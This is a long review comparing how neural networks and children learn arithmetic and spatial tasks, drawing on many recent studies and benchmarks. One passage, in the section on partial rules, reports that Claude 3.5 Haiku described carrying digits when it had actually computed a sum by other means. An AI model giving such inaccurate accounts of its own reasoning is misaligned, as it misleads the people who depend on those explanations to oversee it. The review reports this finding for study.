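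They then replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one. The network's error rate on the lower digits stayed near 90%, no better than guessing. The same thing happened when the answers were correct but the training gave no feedback on the thousands digit. Unlike the network, a pupil can learn to add the units without knowing anything about the thousands. Networks with 100 million weights learned the digits in the same order, as did Pythia-1B, a model already trained on ordinary text.

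But the order isn't the same for all sums. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single-layer network to add two five-digit numbers. The network learned the units first, and learned columns without carries before columns that receive a carry. It had the most trouble when a carry had to pass through several columns. Qiu and colleagues regard this as similar to how people learn.

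The number of addends may explain the difference. Two units digits can form only 100 combinations, which a network could learn one by one, while four can form 10,000. However, the two studies also used different networks and number lengths. Training the same network on sums of two, three and four numbers would test this explanation.

Other studies found that models learn arithmetic in an order similar to people's. In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026), a small model learned addition and subtraction first, then multiplication, then division. In *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), a model learning to count took longer to learn steps with a carry, and longest when the carry passed through several nines, as from 1,999 to 2,000. The model could judge roughly whether the sum of two numbers was larger than a third, but its accuracy fell from 93% to 62% as the sum and the third number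 got closer. Preschool children show a similar pattern and can add quantities approximately before they learn exact sums.

### The middle digits of a product

Multiplication separates the easy digits from the hard ones more clearly than addition does. In 1234 × 5678 = 7006652, the last digit depends only on 4 × 8. The thousands digit depends on four products, 1 × 8, 2 × 7, 3 × 6 and 4 × 5, which add up to 60, plus a carry of 6 from the columns to the right. In general, if aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at 0, and rₖ₋₁ is the incoming carry, then

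digit k of the answer = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k, plus rₖ₋₁) mod 10

where "mod 10" means keeping only the last digit. The middle columns have the most products to add. A person doing long multiplication on paper also has the most to add there.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network to multiply four-digit numbers. It learned the two lowest digits and the highest one first, then the third-lowest, but never the four in between. Fewer than 1% of its complete answers were correct, and a 12-layer network did no better. When the researchers first trained the same two-layer design with the steps written out, then gradually removed the steps, it reached 100%. Two layers were therefore enough for the task, but ordinary training didn't lead the network to a solution.

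Models already trained on text have the same difficulty. In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to multiply numbers with three to five digits. The models got the first and last digits of the product right more than 95% of the time, but accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10% for the longer numbers, no better than guessing. Deng and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts that use only a few digits of the question. The last digits of the two numbers determine the last digit of the product, and their leading digits usually give a good estimate of the first, but no such shortcut works for the middle digits. People can also use these shortcuts, such as to check an answer, but someone who knows long multiplication can work out the other digits instead of guessing.

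### Spaces, reversed answers and written steps

Small changes in how a problem is written can have large effects. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained small networks to multiply four-digit numbers with or without spaces between the digits. The three networks trained with spaces answered 89%, 80% and 78% of problems correctly, while the single network trained without them answered 1% correctly. Even with spaces, the networks learned the outer digits first and the middle ones last, and most of the remaining errors were off by one.

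Each digit is a separate token in both formats, so the spaces don't change how the tokenizer splits the numbers. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the spaces help because, without them, the activity at each digit of the answer has to encode that digit and also predict the next one. A space encodes no digit, so the network can use its position just to predict the next digit. The extra positions might also help by allowing more computation. The spaces would make hardly any difference to a pupil.

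*The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains another benefit of writing the answer backwards, units first. The network can work out the next carry from the digit it has just written, without looking further back. Suppose the digits in the previous column add up to 9. If the network wrote 0 for that column, there must have been an incoming carry, and the column passes one on. If it wrote 9, there is no carry.

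Reversing the digits of the answer raised the accuracy of Qiu and colleagues' network from about 90% to 100% when it multiplied a long number by a single digit. When both numbers were long, reversal alone had no effect, because each column still requires many products, but it raised a deeper network's accuracy from 79% to 99.9%. In division, reversal lowered the deeper network's accuracy from 65% to 30%. Long division starts with the highest digit, so the best order for a network depends on the operation, as it does for people.

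Writing the answer's digits in reverse order doesn't always help a network learn addition. When Zhao and colleagues' network had to write the highest digit last, it still learned that digit first, and it learned more slowly overall. A network may therefore not learn the school method of adding from the lowest digit, even when the output order allows it.

Writing out the steps is another remedy, and Satariyan and colleagues' network reached 100% this way. It is less reliable in larger models. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested successive versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, on two-, four- and six-digit sums. Reasoning step by step raised the final version's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points on the problems it completed both with and without reasoning. On six-digit sums, however, the final version often failed to stop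 reasoning.

The network's design matters too. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026), a network with 321 weights learned to multiply binary numbers of up to 6 digits and then multiplied numbers of 4,096 binary digits without error. It was a neural cellular automaton, which applies the same small rule to every cell repeatedly, so a longer number just requires more repetitions.

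Ordinary language models can also hold a method for addition that training doesn't give them. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote weights directly into small Qwen models instead of training them. The models then added every pair of numbers correctly in a test with numbers of up to 30 digits, while a model fine-tuned on the same practice problems got worse as the numbers grew. But the written method considers only a limited number of columns at a time, so it can fail when five to eight columns in a row, depending on the version, each add up to 9. A run of five or more occurs in only about one in 4,000 random 30-digit sums, so a perfect score on random problems can hide this weakness.

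### Errors that people don't make

People and models both fail to carry digits. People may also misalign numbers, especially when the numbers differ in length or the handwriting is untidy. Networks also make errors that have no obvious human counterpart. When Zhao and colleagues trained a network to sort four numbers, it sometimes mixed up their digits, attaching the end of one number to the beginning of another.

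*Close enough?* describes a less familiar error in multiplication. Qwen3.5-2B made more mistakes on problems with more carries, as people would. But in one column of the answer, its wrong digits were 12.7 times more likely to be an even distance from the correct digit than an odd one. A carry that is off by one changes the digit by one, an odd distance, so such slips can't explain most of these errors. The model seems to have computed whether the digit was odd or even but not which digit it was.

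People and models differ most clearly when the numbers get longer. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) trained GPT-2 on sums of up to six digits, in a format that marks the columns. The model got 99.5% right at those lengths, 58% with one or two more digits, and 1.4% with three or four more. A pupil who can reliably add six-digit numbers can also add ten-digit ones, perhaps with a few more mistakes.

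Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, found a similar failure without making the sums harder. A tiny network trained on all 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99 answered 92% of them correctly in the original two-digit format, such as 49+07. When Shintani put a zero in front of each number, as in 049+007, accuracy fell to 0.08%. The training data included every combination of two digits and a carry, so the failure can't be due to missing examples of column addition. The network had learned to add digits at fixed positions in the text, whereas a pupil learns that the units are at the right-hand end. After training on both formats, it got 44% of the sums with extra zeros right, but almost none of the real three-digit sums.

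## How networks represent numbers internally

A network's errors on sums are only indirect evidence of how it adds, because two different methods can produce the same wrong answer. For some kinds of arithmetic, researchers have also looked at the activity inside a network and changed parts of it to see how the answer changes. They can then check whether a network that makes errors on different problems than people do also calculates differently.

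### Adding on a clock

The best-understood case is clock arithmetic, or modular arithmetic, in which numbers start again from 0 when they reach a limit called the modulus. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer had learned to add modulo 113. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

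The network placed the numbers on circles and added them by adding angles. It used three to eight circles, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). On each circle, the angle of a number a is

θ = 360° × k × a / p

where p is the modulus and k is the number of times the full set of numbers winds around the circle. Here is 9 + 5 modulo 12 on two circles:

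| | k = 1 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of 9 | 270° | 1,350° = 270° |
| Angle of 5 | 150° | 750° = 30° |
| Sum of the angles | 420° = 60° | 300° |
| Angle of 2 | 60° | 300° |
| Angle of 3 | 90° | 450° = 90° |

A full turn around a circle leads back to the same point, so the numbers wrap around without any extra step. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes how the network combines the angles using school trigonometry, including the identity cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. On each circle, the network then takes the cosine of the gap between each possible answer's angle and the sum, and it adds these cosines to get the answer's score. In the example, the correct answer, 2, has no gap on either circle and scores 1 + 1 = 2. The answer 3 is close on the first circle but far off on the second, so it scores 0.87 − 0.87 = 0. The best wrong answers, 0 and 4, each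 score 1.

Networks of this kind first memorize their training examples, then, much later, quite suddenly start getting new ones right. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports that the parts of a method that also works on new examples form before this jump in test scores. They have little effect on the answers at first because the memorized solution interferes with them. Someone judging by test scores alone would therefore think this learning started later than it did.

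One group later found, in networks with a slightly different design, what looked like a second method, which they named "Pizza" to distinguish it from the original "Clock". In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied whole groups of neurons instead of single ones and concluded that both designs use the same method.

### Multiplying on a clock

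Earlier studies had found no such simple pattern in networks that multiply. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that those studies put the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, the powers of 3, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. Since 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, 6 × 4 is 3⁷, which equals 3 modulo 7, just as 24 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 3. Multiplying these numbers modulo 7 is therefore the same as adding their exponents, called discrete logarithms, modulo 6.

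Nguyen trained a network like Nanda's to multiply modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. When the numbers were sorted by discrete logarithm, 496 of the network's 512 neurons each responded almost entirely to a single frequency (one value of k), but none did when the numbers were in their usual order. The network had learned to multiply by adding discrete logarithms on circles. About 80% of repeated training runs gave the same result.

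Even so, modular multiplication can be very hard to learn. In *Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) trained networks to multiply two numbers of up to a million modulo 67. After 600 million examples without repetition, all 30 networks still answered 0 to every problem. When networks instead saw 50 million examples 12 times each, for the same amount of training, 7 of 25 reached 99% accuracy. Whether the task looks learnable thus depends on how often examples repeat as well as how many there are. *Machine Learning for Modular Multiplication* (Lauter, Li and colleagues, 2024) also found that transformers generalized poorly on the task.

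Charton and Kempe point out that discrete logarithms are hard to compute, which is why cryptographers use them, but there are only 66 to learn modulo 67. The obstacle may instead be finding the remainder of a six-digit number, which Nguyen's network never had to do because all its inputs were below 113. Training networks to add equally long numbers modulo 67 would help distinguish between the two explanations.

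### Greatest common divisors

In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) found a clearer mismatch with human methods. The greatest common divisor of two numbers is the largest number that divides both. People can find it with Euclid's algorithm, which divides the larger number by the smaller, then divides the smaller by the remainder, and continues this way until the remainder is zero. For 160 and 120, the first division leaves 40, which divides 120 exactly, so the answer is 40. The method works the same way in any number base.

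Charton's networks, trained on random pairs of numbers up to a million, depended heavily on the base:

| Base | Prime factors of the base | Accuracy on random pairs | Correct divisors from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 81.6% | 7 |
| 10 | 2, 5 | 84.7% | 13 |
| 30 | 2, 3, 5 | 94.7% | 27 |
| 31 | 31 | 61.3% | 2 |
| 420 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 96.8% | 38 |

The last digits of a number show whether it is divisible by factors of the base. In base 10, the last digit is enough for 2 and 5, and the last two digits are enough for 4 and 25. So the base-10 network learned the greatest common divisors 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. When the correct answer was not on this list, it gave the largest listed number that divides it, so it answered 5 instead of 15 and 1 instead of 7. In base 31, the last digit shows only whether 31 divides the number, and the network learned only 1 and 31.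 It still scored 61% because the probability that two random numbers have greatest common divisor k is about 6/(π²k²), or 61% for k = 1.

People who use base 10 also easily spot multiples of 2 and 5, but they can check for other divisors too. The networks sometimes learned other primes after long training. In base 1000, after about 100 rounds of training without visible progress, accuracy on pairs whose greatest common divisor is 3 rose from 0.2% to 93% within five rounds. Charton compares the networks' overall method to a sieve, which sorts numbers by one divisor after another.

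The choice of training examples made a large difference. When Charton drew the numbers uniformly, 90% of them were above 100,000, so the networks hardly ever trained on pairs as small as 6 and 9. Giving them as many one-digit as six-digit numbers raised the base-10 result from 13 correct divisors to 48, and also making large divisors more common raised it to 65. In the best bases, the result reached 91.

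With all the divisors equally common, the network's accuracy on random pairs in base 10 fell from 81% to 6% from one round to the next, while the number of correct divisors stayed at 14. The network was still sorting the pairs into the same groups but labeling the groups differently, so pairs with no common factor got the answer 1 in one round and mostly 11 or 19 in the next. The errors were so regular that Charton worked this out from the answers alone, without examining the network's activity.

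*Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (Africa, Kapoor and Sorg, 2025) reports similar jumps in a network that raised numbers to powers and gave the remainder after dividing by another number, the modulus. Its accuracy for the moduli 23, 46, 69 and 92 rose together from 20% to 100% within 25 rounds of training. This suggests that the network had learned something about multiples of 23, but the researchers found no clear grouping of these multiples in its representations of numbers.

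### A helix in language models

Language models learn about numbers mostly from ordinary text. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three of them, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the following formula describes the representation of a number a well:

h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

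The brackets contain nine quantities, and the matrix C converts them into a pattern of activity. The first grows steadily with the number. The other eight give the number's position on four circles, which it goes around once every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps respectively. A steady rise combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, gives the example of 17 in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The number is at position 1 on the circle of 2, position 2 on the circle of 5, position 7 on the circle of 10 and position 17 on the circle of 100. The circle of 10 encodes the last digit, and the circle of 2 encodes whether the number is odd. Goodfire suggests that the small circles add precision, because 16, 17 and 18 are almost in the same place on the circle of 100.

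Finding these periods in a model doesn't show that it uses them. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. The pattern in the counts probably arises because round numbers are especially common. Fu and colleagues then trained a transformer and an older type of recurrent network on the same text. Both had the periods, but a probe could read a number's last digit only from the transformer. When the researchers replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping the overall frequencies, the transformer's periods remained but the probe did no better than chance. A usable code therefore requires training on numbers in meaningful contexts.

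To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the models' internal activity. They gave GPT-J a sum, a′ + b, and replaced its activity at a′ with its activity for a different number, a. If GPT-J uses this activity to add, its score for the answer a + b should rise. Inserting the real activity for a raised the score by 8.34 points at the most effective layer. Inserting only the helix formula's approximation raised it by 7.21, while a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no meaningful effect. Removing the helix from the activity harmed addition about as much as removing all the activity at that position.

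This is strong evidence that the models use the helix to add. The evidence is weaker for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, where a general-purpose summary of the activity worked better than the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, as Nanda's network does, but they could not isolate the step that turns the helices for a and b into the one for a + b.

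### Partial rules and rough estimates

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, describe arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", a collection of partial rules. In Llama 3 8B, one neuron responds when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and others respond to features such as an even first number. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each slightly raise the scores of answers that fit their rules, and the correct answer, 158, ends up with the highest total.

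About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for the model to calculate correctly, and Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important ones to a recognizable rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Plenty of rules applied to the questions the model got wrong, but they gave the right answer slightly less support. In copies of Pythia saved during training, the rules developed gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

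The two descriptions conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even numbers could be reading the circle of 2, and a neuron that responds to a range could be reading the steady rise or the circle of 100. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the input to GPT-J's most important neurons with values calculated from helices, the model kept about 75% of the performance those neurons contributed. Whether a large set of such rules counts as an algorithm is partly a matter of definition. In both descriptions, the model doesn't add column by column from right to left, carrying as it goes.

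In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar division of labour when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, calculates 36 + 59. One path estimates the size of the answer, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92". Another computes the answer's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

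When asked how it got the answer, Claude said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found the same two paths active as before, so this explanation was wrong. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add.

The component that combines a 6 and a 9 is also active outside sums. For example, the model uses it to correctly predict 1995 as the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. When the researchers replaced it with the component for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. Such tests matter because the tracing method relies on a simplified copy of the model. The method gave the team satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

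The two paths also show why errors can be ambiguous. If the estimate for 36 + 59 came out as 89 instead of 92, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85. A pupil who forgot to carry the 1 would also answer 85. People don't always use the written method. Someone adding in their head might work out 36 + 60 and take away 1.

### Human number sense

People also have a rough sense of size that doesn't depend on any method of calculation. They show a distance effect, meaning they are quicker to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are further apart, so 2 and 9 are easier than 5 and 6. They also show a size effect, meaning they find small numbers easier to compare than large ones the same distance apart, so 1 and 2 are easier than 8 and 9. Psychologists explain both effects with a mental number line compressed at the upper end, as *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026)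 describes. On a logarithmic line, the distance between a and b is |log a − log b|, so 10 and 20 are as far apart as 1 and 2.

Models show some of the same effects as people. Researchers usually measure response times in people, but for models they use confidence or the similarity of representations. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) found a distance effect in GPT-3 for numbers and for the sizes of animals, but not for the order of months or letters. According to *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), a 2023 study by Raj Shah and others found distance, size and ratio effects in language models. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that models' internal number lines are compressed. The cause may differ from the human one, because small numbers are more common in text, so models get more practice with them.

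Models also treat numbers partly as strings of digits. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) found that models' answers about how similar two numbers are could be explained by combining distance on a number line with the number of characters that differ. On the number line, 199 is much closer to 200 than to 299, but it differs from 299 in only one digit and from 200 in all three. Human judgements of numbers also depend on more than size. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* cites experiments in which people's response times jumped at multiples of ten, and others in which people processed tens and units separately.

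### Correct sums behind wrong answers

A model may fail at a task even though it gets the hardest-looking part of the calculation right. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" For intervals of up to one full cycle, it got 82% right for months, 92% for weekdays and 97% for hours on a 24-hour clock. Most errors came when the count passed the end of the cycle, for example from December to January. One might conclude from these scores that the model has trouble with addition that wraps around.

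To work out which month is six months after August, the language model studied by Feucht and colleagues treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February, rather than counting around a 12-month cycle. The researchers showed this by copying the model's internal activity from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem. In over 60% of cases the model then gave the total, such as 14, or the total plus 100, but never a month. Totals of 9 and 21 stayed distinct, although both correspond to September. The same 28 neurons did the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

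The transfers also showed that when the model named the wrong month, it had often computed the correct total but failed to convert it to a month. It missed questions such as which month is twenty months after October. The answer is June, because 10 + 20 = 30 and 30 − 24 = 6. In 63% of the transfers from missed questions, the model had computed the correct total.

Llama represents months on a circle when it reads the word "August", but it doesn't seem to add by moving around that circle, because the circle for the answer appears only several layers after the addition. The account is still incomplete, because directly adjusting the number circles changed the answers only at ten times their normal strength. Still, the tasks share a mechanism for adding, so the lower accuracy on months probably comes more from converting the total into a month than from adding differently.

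## Mental rotation and other spatial tasks

Children understand a good deal about space before they can add. Psychologists use the term core knowledge for the simple principles about objects, actions, number, space and other people that guide young children. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child* (Luo, Li and Deng, 2025) reviews the evidence. Very early in life, children understand that a hidden object, such as a toy under a cloth, still exists. By 36 months, some can work out how an object looks from another person's position. Other ideas take longer. For example, a preschooler may think a row of coins contains more coins after someone spreads it out. Psychologists disagree about whether core knowledge is inborn or learned early, but Luo and colleagues argue that it appears too soon to come from language.

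AI systems often have the opposite strengths. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that tasks that are easy for people can be extremely hard for machines, and the other way round, which became known as Moravec's paradox. Luo and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It came close to people at understanding others' intentions, which children learn at six or seven at the earliest, but failed badly at seeing a scene from another position. They suggest that models are unreliable because they acquire complex abilities without the simple ones that support them in children. Differences in training data could also explain this result, since stories often describe people's intentions but few texts describe how a table looks from the other side.

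### Six tasks for children and models

Mental rotation is a standard test of spatial ability. A person sees two pictures and decides whether the second shows the same unfamiliar shape rotated or a different shape, often its mirror image. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) describes the classic finding that people's response time increases linearly with the angle between the pictures. Psychologists infer that people rotate a mental image step by step. Someone who rotates it at 60° per second would take one second longer for a difference of 120° than for a difference of 60°. Describing the shapes in words helps little, since most descriptions of a left glove, for example, fit a right glove equally well.

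LEVANTE-bench, which Tan and colleagues published in June 2026, includes this test. The data come from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 (1,020 in Colombia, 339 in Germany and 188 in Canada). The researchers gave the same six tasks to 19 open models (256 million to 38 billion parameters) and three commercial models (GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash).

| Task | What the child or model has to do | Choices | Score from guessing |
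|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Match a word to a picture | 4 | 25% |
| Sentence understanding | Match a sentence to a picture | 4 | 25% |
| Maths | Identify numbers, compare them and calculate | 4 | 25% |
| Matrix reasoning | Complete a 3×3 pattern of images | 4 | 25% |
| Theory of mind | Answer questions about what characters in a story believe or feel | 2 to 4 | 25% to 50% |
| Mental rotation | Pick the rotated shape rather than its mirror image | 2 | 50% |

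The models did well on vocabulary, sentences and maths, but poorly on matrix reasoning. All of them scored close to 50% on mental rotation. In preliminary tests on smaller models, the researchers tried hints about mirror images, step-by-step reasoning and other changes to the prompt, but none reliably raised the score above chance.

### Comparing tasks, items and errors

Tan and colleagues compared children and models at three levels, starting with the ranking of whole tasks. The tests adapted to each child, so no child saw every item. The researchers estimated the missing answers from the child's ability and the item's difficulty, using the same kind of formula that Frank used for word learning. Larger models agreed more with the children, and the researchers attribute the remaining gap to the models' high vocabulary scores and very low mental rotation scores.

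Guessing may account for part of this trend. A tiny model that guessed everywhere would score 50% on mental rotation and 25% on vocabulary, so rotation would look like the easier task just because it has fewer choices. The ranking only starts to reflect difficulty once a model is large enough to beat chance on the other tasks. One way to correct a score p for guessing is

(p − c) / (1 − c)

where c is the score from guessing. A score of 50% becomes 0 on mental rotation but (0.50 − 0.25)/0.75 ≈ 0.33 on matrix reasoning. Repeating the comparison with corrected scores would show how much of the trend remains.

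At the second level, the ranking of items within a task, the correlations were mostly positive but small, even for large models. Relative to their own averages in maths, children did better than models on addition and worse on multiplication and fractions. Schools teach fractions late, whereas a model's training text contains school material for all ages. The hardest maths items for models involved counting objects in a picture. In mental rotation, children found flat shapes easier than solid ones, while models did better on the solid ones. This reversal is weak evidence because the models scored barely above chance on the task overall.

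The third level is the choice of wrong answers. Suppose that 60% of children pick the correct answer A, 30% pick B, and 5% each pick C and D. A model that picks A 60% of the time, C 30%, and B and D 5% each has the same accuracy but makes different mistakes. The researchers measured such differences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up the following for every answer x:

(children's share of x) × log₂(children's share of x / model's share of x)

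It is zero when the two patterns are identical, and about 0.65 bits in this example. In maths, sentence understanding and theory of mind, large models answered most like the more able children, and the smallest models most like the less able. A small model can therefore make some of the same mistakes as a young child. In vocabulary and matrix reasoning, the match depended more on the particular model.

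This measure is rough with only ten or so runs per item. A model that would pick D 5% of the time has a 60% chance of never picking it in ten runs, and the researchers then treat D's share as one in a trillion. If 5% of children pick D, that one answer adds almost 1.8 bits, far more than the swapped mistakes add in the example. The measure also gives little information about mental rotation, where there is only one wrong answer to pick.

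### Other people's views and visual search

A child who sees a 6 and can say that someone across the table sees a 9 is showing what psychologists call level-2 perspective-taking. Level 1 is knowing whether the other person can see the number at all. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a test of level 2 in 103 models. A model that rotated the image correctly but misread the result should often confuse similar-looking answers. The models made fewer such mistakes than this would predict, and their written reasoning often treated their own view as the other person's. The researchers conclude that the models relied on superficial cues instead of working out the other view.

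Larger models did no better at perspective-taking in the studies that Luo and colleagues cite, which supports their view that scale alone does not produce core knowledge. But those studies cover models up to about 2024, and companies have since changed more than model size.

Models also fail some visual tasks that don't require them to imagine a movement. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on screenshots of tasks that economists use to measure effort. Every model added three numbers correctly every time, but on average they counted the zeros in a grid of 150 ones and zeros correctly only 27.2% of the time. Counting the zeros takes people patience but hardly any skill, and economists have usually regarded addition as the more demanding task.

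The models also read the sums from an image, so the image format alone can't explain their trouble with the grid. The lowest average, 25.0%, was for small sudoku puzzles, which mostly require reasoning, so not all the hard tasks were visual. Results also varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro counted the zeros correctly in 85% of its runs, so the best model could already usually do the task in May 2026.

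### Scores in late 2026

Models' scores on spatial tasks have risen quickly. At the start of 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest model score on *BabyVision*, a set of 388 visual questions that need little language, with 49.7%, while adults averaged 94.1%. According to The Decoder, Gemini was the only model to beat three-year-olds, and it was well behind six-year-olds. No model scored above 20.5% on counting blocks in a 3D drawing, while people scored 100%.

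By autumn, a model had caught up with people on one spatial task. *Blueprint-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, asks models to draw the floor plan of a flat from about 20 photos of its rooms. A random plan scores 0 and a perfect plan scores 1. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 0.586, the same as people. Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 0.265, and Gemini 3 Flash, one of the models in LEVANTE-bench, did no better than a random plan. The human score comes from only 12 of the 50 flats, so the tie is approximate. The scoring also accepts a mirror image of the correct plan, so it doesn't test whether models can tell mirror images apart, which they failed to do in mental rotation.

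Models have also become much better at spotting mistakes in assembled furniture. Epoch AI, a research group, shows them photos of wrongly built IKEA furniture along with the instructions. The best score rose from 28% in November 2025 to about 80% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026). The test has 60 photos, according to DoNews' *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率*, so chance could move the newer score by about ten points either way, too little to explain the 52-point rise. Neither report gives a human score.

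In September 2026, Boris Power, OpenAI's head of applied research, said that spatial reasoning had been one of the few areas where people were far ahead of computers, and that Astra had closed the gap. Sina's *OpenAI应用研究主管谈空间推理，称Astra已补上人类少数优势* (2026) also quotes an independent researcher whose own spatial test Astra completed without mistakes.

The gap hasn't closed everywhere. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (October 2026) describes a test of what people take in from a scene without much thought. One question shows a long library shelf and asks whether two more books would fit. There is room in the gaps between the books, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered three times that there was too little space. In another question, the models misjudged whether the chains between a team of horses and a plough were taut. These few examples can't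 show how often such mistakes happen.

The commercial models in LEVANTE-bench are older than any of these, so its near-chance result for mental rotation may not hold for the newest systems. Testing the newest systems on the same items would be easy because the items are public, but for the same reason the items may be in the training data. Researchers would therefore need to test with newly drawn shapes as well.

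### Encoding a shape and using it

A vision-language model has two main parts. An image encoder divides the picture into patches and turns them into patterns of activity, and a language model processes these patterns together with the question. The combined system can fail either because the encoder loses the relevant information or because the language model doesn't use it.

In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) tested vision encoders by themselves. They made 20,000 pairs of images for each of seven versions of the task, which used block shapes, written words or pieces of fruit on a table. Half the pairs showed the same thing from two angles, and in the other half the second view was mirrored. They then trained a probe on each layer's activity to tell the two cases apart.

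When the camera moved around a block shape at a constant height, every type of encoder compared in detail carried some useful information in at least one layer. For one shape turned through a full circle, the activity in the best layers of two encoders also traced a circle, much like the circles that networks use for clock arithmetic. When the shapes could turn freely, the probe did better than chance only with the largest version of DINOv3, an encoder from Meta, and only in its deeper layers.

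The information was usually strongest in the middle layers and faded towards the end. A language model that received only the final layer's output might therefore get too little of it to solve the task, even if the encoder had represented the angle in earlier layers. Mason and colleagues also found that accuracy fell with larger angles, and they compare this to people taking longer to respond at larger angles. The similarity may be superficial, because an encoder does the same number of steps for every picture. Accuracy may fall just because larger rotations change more of the image.

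The encoder's training made a clear difference. Google's ViT, which learned to name objects in labelled photos, did worse than encoders that learned without such labels. Some of ViT's training photos were flipped left to right with the label unchanged, which rewards a network for ignoring the difference between a shape and its mirror image. Flipped pictures can't be the whole explanation, though, because DINOv3 also trained on them.

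The most direct comparison of encoding and use comes from BedBench, a set of 13 spatial tasks introduced in *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026). In the task that was hardest for models, participants see an object made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks from two opposite sides and have to say how many blocks there are of each colour, with every number correct. Of 30 volunteers, 28 succeeded (93.3%), while the best of 16 models scored 7.2%. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none of the newest generation.

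Strict scoring makes the gap look larger. Someone who gets each colour right 90% of the time would get all eight colours of an object right only 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). But the open models got only about a third of the colours present right even when each was scored separately. Asking about one colour at a time hardly helped.

The researchers then tested one open model, Qwen3.5-27B, in several ways:

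| Test | Completely correct |
|---|---|
| Model counts the colours of a 3D object | 3.0% |
| Model counts the same blocks laid out as flat tiles | 52.4% |
| Probe reads the counts from the activity that the language model receives | 65.0% |
| Model counts the colours of a 3D object after fine-tuning | 68.6% |
| Fine-tuned model names the most common colours from the images | 35.0% |
| Fine-tuned model names the most common colours from its own counts, given as text | 74.2% |

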